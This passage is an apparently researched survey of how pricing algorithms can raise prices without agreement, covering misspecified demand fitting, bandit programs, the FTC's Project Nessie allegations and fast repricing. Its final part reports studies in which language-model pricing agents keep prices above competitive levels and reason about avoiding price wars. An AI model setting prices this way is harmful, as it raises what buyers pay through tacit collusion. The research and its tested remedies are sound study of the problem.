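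*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) studies two sellers. Each repeatedly estimates demand as a function of its own price alone, as a monopolist would, and uses the estimate to set its next price. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate demand, prices can converge to the Nash price, the monopoly price, or many other prices that vary with the starting data. The sellers can also earn more than they would at the Nash price.

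### How starting data can fix the price

Suppose each seller's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. The Nash price is then 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. These are the two steel mills from the first section, with prices measured in units of $60. Each seller fits a straight line to its own prices and sales and charges the most profitable price on that line. The table shows the results for three starting histories when sales don't vary at random.

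| Starting prices of the two sellers | Each seller's average sales | Fitted line | Price both charge next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.6, then both at 0.8 | 0.70 at 0.6; 0.60 at 0.8 | 1 − 0.5p | 1 |
| One at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, then the reverse | 0.90 at 0.4; 0.60 at 0.6 | 1.5 − 1.5p | 0.5 |
| All four combinations of 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.75 at 0.6; 0.55 at 0.8 | 1.35 − p | 0.675 |

In the first history, the sellers raised their prices at the same time. Each lost few customers because its rival also charged more, so both fitted lines make demand look insensitive to price. When both sellers then charge 1, each sells 0.5, exactly as its line predicts. Refitting therefore changes nothing, and each seller earns 0.5 per period instead of 0.44 at the Nash price. A seller that cut its price to 0.75 on its own would earn 0.56, but its line predicts only 0.47.

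In the second history, the prices moved in opposite directions, so demand looks more sensitive than it is. The sellers get stuck at 0.5, below the Nash price, and again their lines predict their sales perfectly. The sellers changed their prices independently of each other only in the third history. There, each seller's line has the correct slope, and the price stays close to 2/3.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, give the general formula. With any number of sellers, let each one's sales be

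q = a − b × (own price) + c × (average rival price).

If a seller fits a line to its own prices and sales, the slope of the line is

−b + c × (covariance of own and rivals' prices / variance of own price).

The ratio in brackets is the amount by which rivals' prices have typically risen when the seller's own price rose by 1. The seller's own increase reduces its sales by b, and the rivals' increase brings back c times the ratio. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the fitted effect of the seller's own price includes the effect of rivals' prices, which were left out. The same bias made the measured elasticity of labour supply too low when several employers expanded at once.

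Suppose all the sellers have the same average price and every pair of prices has the same correlation ρ, a measure of co-movement that is 0 for unrelated prices and 1 for prices that move in step. Refitting then leaves the price unchanged at

a / (2b − c(1 + ρ)).

When a and b are 1 and c is 1/2, this gives a price of 2/3 for a correlation of 0, 0.8 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1 for a correlation of 1. Baek and colleagues point out that sellers would charge the same prices if each counted a fraction ρ of its rivals' profits as its own, so a correlation of 0.5 has the same effect on prices as an agreement to value each dollar of a rival's profit at 50 cents.

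### How independent sellers drift together

In the first history, the sellers reached the monopoly price because their starting prices happened to move together. Cooper and colleagues left open how likely such a history is. Baek and colleagues therefore assumed that each seller first sets random prices for a period, independently of the others, and only then starts fitting lines and optimizing. They found that the sellers' prices can still move together.

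Suppose two sellers each try random prices for ten periods, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If their prices are exactly uncorrelated, each seller's first fitted line has the correct slope, and the price it picks is 0.625, the true best response to a rival charging 0.5. Both sellers move to 0.625 in the same period, so each loses few customers. Because 0.625 is well above the earlier prices, that period strongly influences the next fit, and the fitted slope changes from −1 to about −0.82. If sales don't vary at random, the next four prices are 0.71, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.94.

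The sellers passed the Nash price in the second period of optimizing, although neither knew the other existed. Without the bias, each would have best-responded to its rival's average past price, a process known to lead to the Nash price in this kind of market.

The bias lasts because the sellers' prices stay on the same side of their own past averages. Suppose one seller's price stopped rising and its past average caught up with it. The slope of its fitted demand line would then stop changing, but its rivals' prices would still be raising its sales, so its best price would not fall. Baek and colleagues proved that no seller's price can be the first to cross its own average, so the prices keep adding to the correlation.

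Falling prices have the same effect. If the two sellers start with prices around 0.9, both cut to 0.725 in the first period. Neither gains many customers, because the other has cut its price too, and both conclude that demand is insensitive to price. Their next prices are 0.82 and 0.83, and they eventually settle at about 0.85.

Baek and colleagues proved that prices end up above the Nash price whenever sellers' average starting prices lie in either of two regions they call best-response cones. In the upper cone, every seller starts above its best response to its rivals' average price and so cuts its price first; in the lower cone, every seller starts below its best response and raises its price first. Starting averages of 0.8 and 0.9 are in the upper cone, because the best responses are 0.725 and 0.7. Averages of 0.5 and 0.9 are in neither cone, because the lower-priced seller raises its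 price to 0.725 while the higher-priced one cuts to 0.625.

With two sellers, the cones cover at least a quarter of the possible combinations of starting prices. This may understate how often prices rise, because firms usually consider what others charge when they set prices, and sellers with similar starting prices are more likely to be in a cone. Baek and colleagues calculated the outcome for ten sellers whose starting averages all lay within a common range, and repeated this for many ranges. For 79 percent of the ranges, the average final price was above the Nash price of 0.667. The average final price over all ranges was 0.758. The lowest was 0.652, slightly below the Nash price, and the highest was 1.

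They also worked out how high prices go when all sellers start around the same price, s. If the starting prices vary very little and the sellers then optimize forever, a price s between the Nash and monopoly prices persists. If s is anywhere else, the sellers end up at the monopoly price. Oddly, sellers starting just below the Nash price therefore end up charging more than sellers starting just above it. Prices that start by rising can stop only when they equal their own past averages, and if the starting prices barely varied, this happens only at the monopoly price. Prices that start by falling stay below their past averages, so they never climb back above s.

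The jump at the Nash price is less sharp in practice. Baek and colleagues simulated 2,500 pairs of sellers with starting prices around 0.66 and ran each pair for 10,000 periods. About a quarter of the pairs stayed near the Nash price, and the rest moved close to the monopoly price. Ten thousand periods is more than 27 years of daily prices, or a little over a year of hourly ones, and demand would have to stay the same throughout. Sellers that start further from the Nash price need much less time, as the example starting at 0.5 shows.

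### Rents in Boston

Real sellers offer different products and face demand curves that aren't straight lines. To see whether this matters, Baek and colleagues simulated the rental market in central Boston. They took a representative set of 801 rentals and 920 households from census data, and used Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of what renters want. They treated each rental as a separate firm and chose its costs so that the rents people actually paid were the Nash rents. A single owner of all the rentals would have charged about 25 percent more.

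Each simulated landlord tried random rents for 50 periods. For the next 450 periods, it fitted a demand curve to its own rents and occupancy, and charged the best rent for that curve. The median rent ended above the Nash level for most starting points from 20 percent below to 30 percent above the observed rents. The tenth-percentile rent also ended above it, except when the starting rents were close to the observed ones. Rents rose towards the monopoly level when the landlords started with similar rents far from the observed ones.

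In a second set of simulations, Baek and colleagues varied the number of periods. Rents were above the Nash level after five periods of optimizing, and most of the increase came within 50 periods. Fifty periods is a long time if landlords reset rents once a year, but not if they use software that updates rents every day.

A fitted curve can be unreliable even in a market with many small participants, where it looked safest, if they all use the same method. In this market of 801 participants, a single landlord's rent hardly affects the others, but when hundreds of landlords raise their rents together, they greatly affect each one's occupancy.

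The simulation is not evidence that Boston's landlords have done this. Baek and colleagues assumed that observed rents were competitive, so if landlords already have some joint pricing power, the simulated increases are measured from the wrong baseline. They also assumed that each rental has its own landlord, which leaves out companies that own many buildings. Those companies would have a reason to keep rents high even with a perfect model of demand.

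### Sellers that never stop experimenting

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) finds that sellers who ignore their rivals can reach the Nash price. Each seller sets prices in batches. During a batch, it varies its price slightly around a central value. It then fits a linear demand curve to the data from that batch alone and, for the next batch, moves its central price part of the way towards the price that would be best if that curve were correct. Prices converge to the Nash price if the sellers experiment independently and demand is not too sensitive to rivals' prices or too sharply curved.

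The central prices may still drift up together from one batch to the next, as they do in Baek and colleagues' model. But this drift never enters the regression, because every batch starts afresh and prices change within it only through the random tests. Baek and colleagues' sellers stop testing before they begin to optimize, and they keep all their old data. Most of the price variation they learn from therefore comes from their own optimizing, which they all do in much the same way.

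Old data could also mislead Besbes and Zeevi's lone seller, but a seller with rivals has another reason to discard old data. However, discarding data leaves fewer observations for each estimate.

Light and Wang's result requires sellers to test prices independently. Suppose each seller switches between a normal price and a slightly higher test price. If a seller's rival also tests in 70 percent of the periods when the seller tests, and in 30 percent of the periods when it doesn't, the ratio in the slope formula is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With the demand curve used above, prices then converge to 0.77. If both sellers always test at the same time, prices converge to the monopoly price of 1. Each seller acts as if it expected its rival to follow its price changes, although it has no beliefs about the rival.

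Sellers could easily test prices at the same time without planning or agreeing to do so. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often sellers' software can request data and update prices, which encourages sellers to do both in batches at regular times. Musolff found that many repricing programs on Amazon reset their prices at night. Holiday sales move many prices at once, and sellers that use the same pricing company may get their updates on the same schedule.

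Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) also find that learning can lead to competitive prices if a stability condition holds. Their abstract, in Singapore Management University's *Operations Management Summer Camp 2026* (2026), describes three ways prices can rise instead. First, sellers' price tests may be correlated, or market-wide shocks may hide the effect of competition. Second, sellers may experiment too little, or affect each other's sales too strongly, for the condition to hold. Third, a better-informed seller that can time its price changes may deliberately lead its rival to underestimate how sensitive demand is. The advertiser that refused to pay more than 10 cents similarly exploited a program that learns from whatever data it receives.

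Yang, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Driven to Collusion*, find that independent price tests alone lead to the Nash price, but prices can rise if sellers also imitate each other's prices. Imitation makes prices move together, so it fits the same explanation. Sellers ignore their rivals in both the competitive results and the others, so the difference is whether enough of the price variation in each seller's data is unrelated to what its rivals were doing.

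### Programs that test prices in step

A seller can also set prices without fitting a demand curve. A bandit algorithm records the profit from each price and uses that record to choose the next price. One common version, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus that is larger for prices tried less often, then charges the price with the highest score. A monopolist that uses UCB will eventually find its best price, whatever the shape of its demand curve.

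*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies two sellers that each run UCB and ignore the other. In the simplest case, each seller chooses between a high price and a low price, and profits don't vary at random. Suppose the prices are 1 and 0.75, with the demand curve used above. A seller always earns more at the low price: 0.56 rather than 0.50 if its rival charges 1, and 0.47 rather than 0.38 if its rival charges 0.75. But both sellers earn more when both charge 1 (0.50 each) than when both charge 0.75 (0.47 each).

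In the first two periods, each program tries each price once. The two programs then have identical records, whether or not they tried the prices in the same order, so they make the same choice in every later period. From then on, each program earns 0.50 when it charges 1 and 0.47 when it charges 0.75, and it never again observes what happens when only one seller cuts its price. Hansen and colleagues proved that the share of periods in which either program charges the low price shrinks towards zero.

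Random variation in profits can break this pattern by giving the two programs different records. Hansen and colleagues simulated pairs of programs for two million periods, with 91 possible prices, a Nash price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. The median final price was between 0.45 and 0.48 when the random variation was large, and 0.75 when it was small. In 69 percent of the simulations with small variation, the two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other. Hansen and colleagues write that such sellers overestimate how sensitive their demand is to price, but prices rise when sellers underestimate it, as in Baek and colleagues' formula.

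A tiny amount of independent experimentation was enough to prevent this. Hansen and colleagues tested programs that charged the most profitable price so far in 99 percent of periods and a random price in the rest. These programs ended up charging about 0.41, however much profits varied.

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) found in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that bandit algorithms rarely lead to high prices. They proved that one large class of algorithms converges to the Nash price, or to a price next to it, in several standard models of price competition. Algorithms in this class almost never choose a price whose average profit is clearly lower than another's. Among the bandit algorithms in their main experiments, only UCB led to high prices, and only when every seller ran the same version of it. Even then, the effect was much weaker with more than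 three sellers.

These results are reassuring only if competing sellers use different programs. If many of them buy the same software, UCB's problem could be common. The results also don't cover fitting demand curves, which Baek and colleagues think is closer to what most firms do.

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of synchronized pricing in 830 popular Amazon products by correlating the prices of each product's two most prominent sellers over time. The correlations were mostly close to 0 or 1, as in their simulations. Products with steadier demand tended to have higher correlations, and their two main sellers charged more relative to other sellers. However, the researchers had to infer the steadiness of demand from the number of new reviews, and they couldn't observe the sellers' costs or programs. Two sellers that buy from the same wholesaler might also change their prices together,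 so this is fairly weak evidence.

### Whether more tests or more data would help

Sellers that fit demand lines to their own sales avoid the risks of modeling other agents, but they can still hold prices at the monopoly level. An inspector would find nothing suspicious in a single seller's records, because its curve may fit its data perfectly and its price is the best one for that curve.

More price experimentation should help, because it adds variation that is unrelated to the rivals. But if the sellers experiment only at the beginning, it may just delay the price increase. If the two sellers that started around 0.5 had varied their starting prices three times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.15, their second price after they began to optimize would have been 0.64 instead of 0.71. But by Baek and colleagues' equations, they would still eventually end up at 0.95 or higher. The extra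 experimentation would benefit customers more if the sellers started around 0.9, because they would settle at about 0.78 instead of 0.85.

Light and Wang's result shows that experiments are more effective when they continue indefinitely. Small experiments cost little. A seller that keeps varying its price around the Nash price gives up about 0.6 percent of its profit if the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 5 percent if it is 0.15. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest between eight pricing programs in which too much exploration hurt performance significantly.

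Another remedy is to add rivals' prices to the regression. This would still be a fitted curve, so it would not compromise mind-model safety. Light and Wang's sellers converge to the Nash price, even when their experiments are correlated, if each seller includes every rival's price. Sellers may also have their own reasons to do this, since ignoring competitors in the pricing contest did more harm when there were more competitors or when customers were more sensitive to price.

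The regression can separate the two effects only if the prices have sometimes moved separately. In the first history in the table, the two sellers' prices were always identical, so a seller that added its rival's price to the regression could not tell whether its sales depended on its own price, its rival's price or both. It would still have to run independent tests.

Tracking only some rivals can push prices below the Nash price. Light and Wang describe a market in which small sellers track one major seller but not each other. All the sellers' price experiments are positively correlated, but once a small seller accounts for the major seller's price, the remaining changes in the other small sellers' prices tend to run opposite to its own. It then overestimates how sensitive its demand is to its price and may charge less than the Nash price. As sellers track more of their rivals, prices can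 therefore fall below the Nash price before they rise back to it. Tracking every rival can be difficult, because an online seller may compete with local shops and other websites whose prices it can't easily collect.

In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs that observed each other's past prices kept prices high by learning to punish any rival that cut its price. A program that uses rivals' prices only to estimate its own demand does not do this, but a more flexible program given the same data might learn to.

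When both sellers in the example charge 1, either could raise its profit from 0.50 to 0.56 by testing lower prices on its own and discarding its old data, so competition gives each seller a reason to find the mistake. A software company that sets prices for both has less reason to look for it, because its clients earn 0.50 each at the monopoly price and only 0.44 each at the Nash price.

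## Software that predicts whether rivals will follow a price rise

The sellers that fitted demand curves to their own sales drove prices up without noticing that their rivals were reacting. A seller can also measure those reactions and exploit them. It might find that when it adds a dollar to a price, its main rival usually adds 50 cents within a week. This figure describes what the rival does but not why, so it is still a response function, though for one competitor instead of a whole market.

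### One number for a rival's reaction

*On the long-time behavior of a continuous duopoly model* (Torcicollo, 2015) describes a conjectural variation as a firm's belief about how its competitor may react if it changes its output. Arthur Bowley proposed the idea in 1924, and it also applies to prices. Let r be the amount by which a seller expects its rival's price to rise when it raises its own price by 1. If r is 0, the seller expects no reaction, and if r is 1, it expects the rival to match the whole increase.

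A seller that expects its rival to follow a price increase expects to lose fewer sales, so it charges more. If both sellers reason this way, they charge the price given by Baek and colleagues' formula, with r in place of the correlation between sellers' prices. In the earlier two-seller example, where a seller's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's, that price is 0.67 (the Nash price) when r is 0, 0.8 when r is 1/2, and 1 (the monopoly price) when r is 1. Light and Wang therefore present their result as a way for sellers to arrive at conjectural variations by learning.

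The standard objection is that r reduces a series of moves and countermoves to one number. If the sellers set prices once and simultaneously, neither can react to the other, so r should be 0. If they compete every month, each seller's reaction depends on what it expects the other to do later, and it may differ between small and large increases. The sellers' beliefs may also contradict each other. If both believe that r is 1/2, each will add only about 0.29 to its price when the other adds 1, so a small test would show that both are wrong. Fisher made the same complaint about the rivals in economists' models. In this example, the only r that would pass such a test is about 0.27, which gives a price of 0.73.

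A seller that only wants a forecast may not need a model of its rival's reasoning. Suppose the rival's prices come from a program that copies the cheapest competitor. Then r, the share of a price rise that the rival matches, depends on that program, and the seller can measure it by raising a few prices and watching what happens. This works even if the rival's reaction varies. If the rival matches the full increase half the time and ignores it otherwise, the average r is 1/2. With this demand curve, the seller's expected profit depends only on the rival's average price, so its best price is the same as if the rival always matched half the increase.

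### What the FTC alleges about Project Nessie

In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon over its pricing practices. One claim concerns a pricing tool Amazon called Project Nessie. No court has yet decided whether the FTC's account of the tool is true.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other online stores' pricing programs followed its prices, and found that they often matched its increases. Amazon then built Nessie to predict, for a given product, how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase. It allegedly used the tool from about 2014 to 2019.

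In passages of the complaint that GeekWire published, the FTC alleges that Amazon's ordinary pricing program usually followed other stores, copying their price increases and cuts to the penny. A store competing with such a program should expect an r of 1, so it has little to gain from cutting prices. The FTC attributes the idea to Jeff Wilke, a former Amazon executive, and alleges that Amazon thought of it as a "game theory approach". If so, Amazon's executives reasoned about rivals, and the program only had to copy prices.

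Amazon raised its price where its Nessie tool predicted that a rival would follow. It kept the higher price if the rival did follow, and otherwise the tool returned the price to normal, according to a Wall Street Journal report that GeekWire summarised.

Other stores often took a while to follow, and in the meantime Amazon was more expensive. The FTC alleges that Amazon considered a price increase worthwhile if other stores followed at least 20 percent of the time. The two-seller example gives a similar threshold. At the Nash price of 0.667, each seller earns 0.444. If one of them raises its price to 0.75, it earns 0.469 if the other follows and 0.438 if the other doesn't, so the increase raises its average profit if the chance of being followed is above 22 percent. The threshold is much lower if the seller can cancel failed increases. For example, if the rival takes a day to follow, and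 the seller drops a failed increase after that day but keeps a successful one for nine more, a chance of about 3 percent is enough.

A rival might follow a price rise for different reasons. While the first seller charges 0.75, its rival earns 0.472 by staying at 0.667 and 0.469 by following. A manager who expects the increase to last should not match it. A manager who realises that the first seller will cancel the increase unless the rival follows should match it, because earning 0.469 is better than returning to 0.444. A program that copies prices will match it without comparing anything. A tool like Nessie needs to know only how often each store follows, and can ignore the reasons as long as its owner keeps behaving in the same way. If the owner stops cancelling failed increases, the second manager no longer has a reason to follow, but the copying program will still do so. The owner could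 not tell from the old frequencies which kind of rival it faces, which is a small-scale example of the Lucas critique.

The FTC alleges that, by Amazon's own calculations, Nessie generated more than $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 through 2018, including $334 million in 2018. Amazon sold fewer units because of the higher prices but earned more on the rest. In April 2018 alone, customers allegedly bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, spending almost $194 million. The profit figures exclude whatever shoppers overpaid at stores that followed Amazon's price rises. The FTC also alleges that Amazon rotated the products involved and paused the tool during the holiday season and its Prime Day sale, when more people were paying attention to prices. Amazon paused it in 2019, but an executive allegedly asked in January 2022 about turning it back on with "some new targeting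 logic".

### Amazon's answer and the lawsuit

Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle said that the FTC's claim "grossly mischaracterizes this tool". In his full statement, which GeekWire printed, Doyle said that Amazon used Nessie to try to stop its price matching from leading to prices too low to sustain. He said that Amazon ran it for a few years on a subset of products and scrapped it because it didn't work as intended.

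The FTC's and Amazon's accounts of Nessie could describe the same mechanism. Suppose two stores match each other's prices, and one cuts a $20 item to $12 by mistake. Both then stay at $12, because each is matching the other. One store has to raise its price first, and it would help to know whether the other will follow. A tool that predicts this could help return the price to $20, but it could also help raise it from $20 to $25. The FTC alleges that Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit, which would be hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation. Records of which prices rose, and from what level, should help settle how Amazon used it.

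Amazon asked the court to dismiss the Nessie claim, arguing that a company is free to set its own prices and is not liable when other firms respond without any agreement. Judge John Chun refused in the *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (September 2024). Under the test he took from a 1984 appeal decision, firms in a concentrated market may knowingly charge parallel prices, but a firm's conduct can be unfair, even with no agreement, if it had an anticompetitive purpose or no independent legitimate reason. The FTC had alleged that Amazon aimed its increases at products whose sellers would probably match them, and Chun held that this was enough to allege an anticompetitive purpose. A judge must assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the order contains no finding about what Nessie did. If the same test applies at trial, the tool's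 simplicity is unlikely to be much of a defence, because the test concerns what the company was trying to do.

In March 2025, the judge permanently dismissed the claims that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had added against Amazon over the project under their own laws. *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, a timeline of the case by the legal news service Law360, reports that the judge found nothing "unconscionable" about the project and nothing deceptive about its concealment. The ruling did not cover the FTC's own claim.

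MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) gives the trial date as 29 March 2027. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, the two sides have since argued over whether to keep that date, because delays to another California case against Amazon could affect the schedule. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides answered each other's main pretrial motions on 25 November 2026, and that replies are due on 23 December. Chun will decide the case without a jury.

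### Why a fast program can raise prices by itself

A pricing program can change how its rivals behave without predicting anything. Brown and MacKay (2023) argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that a program that reacts quickly to other sellers' prices acts as a commitment, and that this can raise prices without collusion.

One study collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two did so only early on Sundays. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest made 13 and 34 percent more changes than usual to their own prices for it over the next three days. The fastest retailer was also the cheapest. The same products cost about 10 percent more at the daily retailer and about 30 percent more at the weekly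 ones.

In their model, a slow seller sets its price for the week, knowing that a fast rival will soon respond. With the demand curve used above, the fast seller's best response is 0.5 plus a quarter of the slow seller's price. The slow seller therefore faces an r of 1/4, and can rely on it because this response is in the fast seller's interest. If the response is almost immediate, the slow seller's best price is 0.714 and the fast seller then charges 0.679, both above the Nash price of 0.667. Without any threats or agreement, the slow seller earns 0.446 and the fast one 0.460, compared with 0.444 each at the Nash price.

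A pricing rule that stays fixed until somebody rewrites it has the same effect as fast repricing. Brown and MacKay suggest that economists abandoned conjectural variations largely because it was hard to justify assumptions about how a rival would react. Pricing software may provide that justification, since the reaction is now written into a program.

Prices can go higher if both sellers commit to rules that depend on each other's prices. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear rules can support even the monopoly price, without any scheme for punishing price cuts. Badly chosen rules can make prices keep rising. One bookseller on Amazon set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

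For the five retailers, Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time. The estimate depends on the model correctly explaining why the slow retailers charge more. Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs explain little of the price difference, but they acknowledge that demand may differ between retailers. People who buy medicine from a familiar pharmacy chain may care less about the price.

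### Coercing a rival that only fits a curve

A fast seller can do better still if it also sticks to its rule for many periods. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) show that such a seller can push prices up even if its rival cares only about current profit. The rival charges more because it knows that the program will quickly undercut a price that is too low. In some cases, customers are worse off than if the two firms colluded.

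The rival does not need to know that the program exists. Brown and MacKay also study a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and keeps moving its price in whichever direction earns more. Two such sellers would reach the Nash price if they set prices simultaneously. But suppose a fast seller always charges 0.1 less than its rival. Whenever the rival lowers its price, the fast seller does too, so the rival gains few customers and learns that its demand is insensitive to price. With the demand curve used above, the rival settles at 0.95 and earns 0.451. The fast seller charges 0.85 and earns 0.531, which is more than the 0.5 it would earn if both charged the monopoly price.

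The designer has to understand how the rival learns in order to choose a good rule, but the program that applies the rule only subtracts 0.1 from a number. The program would pass any test of mind-model safety, and an inspector who searched it for a model of the rival would find none, because the model was used only to choose the rule.

### Petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. According to Brown and MacKay, the study's main finding was that adoption led to more frequent price changes and higher prices. Brown and MacKay's earlier paper discusses a 2020 version of the study, in which the effect in markets with two competitors appeared only where both had adopted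 the software.

Brown and MacKay think this pattern points to collusion or to two programs that each commit to a rule. It fits less well with their model of one fast and one slow seller, in which a single program is enough to raise both prices. But the pattern would also be consistent with two programs that each estimate a demand curve and ignore the other, as in Baek and colleagues' simulations. Assad and colleagues saw the stations' prices but not how the software worked, so they could not tell whether it modelled competitors, predicted their reactions or only estimated demand.

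Byrne and colleagues studied the opposite change, in which a legal settlement left one petrol retailer unable to observe its rivals' prices and react to them quickly. According to Brown and MacKay, Byrne's team found that differences in speed between sellers raise prices. Slowing down one seller may therefore not help customers. In Brown and MacKay's earlier model, prices fall to the Nash level if all sellers can update equally often and none commits to a rule. An online marketplace could impose equal speeds on its sellers, but the 2025 paper finds that one that prioritizes sellers' profits would do better to let some react faster than others.

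## Language-model pricing agents that reason about rivals

Brown and MacKay's fast seller could coerce its rival with a program that only subtracted 0.1 from a number, because the designer had already worked out how the rival learns. A language model can do some of that work itself by reading past prices, writing down a guess about how a rival would react to a price cut, and setting its own price accordingly. The guess is a rudimentary explicit model of another agent. A language model is worth paying for only if it earns the seller more than a simpler program would, but buyers may be worse off whether or not it does.

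### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

The pricing programs mentioned earlier that punished price cuts used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that the programs learned to punish price cuts without communicating, and that prices gradually returned to a high level after each punishment. A Q-learner has no model of its rival, but its estimates can reflect that a price cut today leads to lower profits later.

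*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews several later studies that made this result look more fragile. In some, programs charged high prices only because they had explored too little. Another found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from the profits that other prices would have earned. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out that Q-learners also need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them. Language models come already trained, so Fish and colleagues asked whether these models would keep prices high without these drawbacks.

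### Two instructions for GPT-4

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 periods in the market Calvano and colleagues had used. The products differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rival keeps some customers. Each unit costs 1 to make, the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Every period, each copy received its cost, a rough price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the period before. It did not receive the demand curve and was not told that its rival was a program.

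Both versions of the instructions called for the highest long-run profit. One added a warning not to undermine profitability, and the other added that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each version, prices generally ended above the Nash price. The warning about profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, the copies given this warning also answered that undercutting increases sales.

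Judging by their notes, the copies may have set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period, replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

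The replacement also erased the copy's other notes, but this alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. So the written reasoning influences the price. The effect in one period is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the Nash and monopoly prices, but it might build up over many periods.

The evidence that the copies punished price cuts is weaker. When one seller lowered its price by 10 cents, a rival with the profitability warning lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next period. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But a seller that only best-responded would also follow a price cut, by 2.5 cents in the example of the two steel mills.

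Fish and colleagues found high prices again with the newer GPT-5.2. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the two instructions, but lower prices overall. With the profitability warning, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the other instruction, the average price was below the Nash price. The wording therefore seems to affect prices with both models, but how high they go depends on the model.

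Garra also tested three remedies. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate pricing above the Nash level. Charging the sellers for expected damages brought prices close to the Nash level. Adding a seller that behaved at random was the strongest remedy and pushed prices below the Nash price for that larger market.

### When the cheapest seller takes every customer

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, chose a market where high prices should be harder to sustain. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 0.10 to make. Buyers want 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36. They buy everything from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. Most of the programs choose from 21 prices, spaced 0.013 apart from 0.10 to 0.36.

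If both sellers charge 0.139, each earns 19.5 a period, and either could earn 26 by dropping to 0.126. If both charge 0.126, each earns 13, and either would still earn 13 by dropping to 0.113, so neither gains by cutting. The competitive prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. At the monopoly price of 0.36, each would earn 130.

Bichler and colleagues first ran seven standard learning programs against each other for ten million periods. One was UCB, the bandit algorithm that had produced high prices in earlier work. Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in five of the seven with it.

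Most programs that learn only from their own profits are slow to settle on prices. These pairings took between 100,000 and 10 million periods, with a median of about 600,000, or 68 years if prices change hourly. Full-information learners use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Two of them reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods.

The researchers then tested Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, mainly in two set-ups. A raw-history agent sees both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and posts one price each period, much like Fish and colleagues' sellers. A summary agent receives a table of its average sales and profit at each price it has tried recently, but does not see its rival's prices. Every 25 periods it assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and the simulation draws its prices at random using those probabilities.

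Two raw-history agents kept prices high and left buyers with 15 percent of the surplus, which is the gap between what buyers would pay and what the goods cost to make. That implies an average price of about 0.32. Two summary agents soon cut their prices almost to cost, so buyers kept 95 percent of the surplus, which implies an average price of about 0.11.

To find out what caused the difference, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time, using the market that Fish and colleagues studied. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the Nash price. A full summary set-up, updated every 50 periods, brought prices to 13 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. These figures are approximate because each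 version had only five runs, and individual runs varied widely when the information changed.

The agents' notes depended on the information they received. With raw histories and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of the notes discussed the rival, for example by planning to avoid a price war. With summaries and hidden prices, only 3 to 6 percent did. A firm can therefore strongly influence whether a language model reasons about rivals by choosing which data to send it.

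### Profits against other programs

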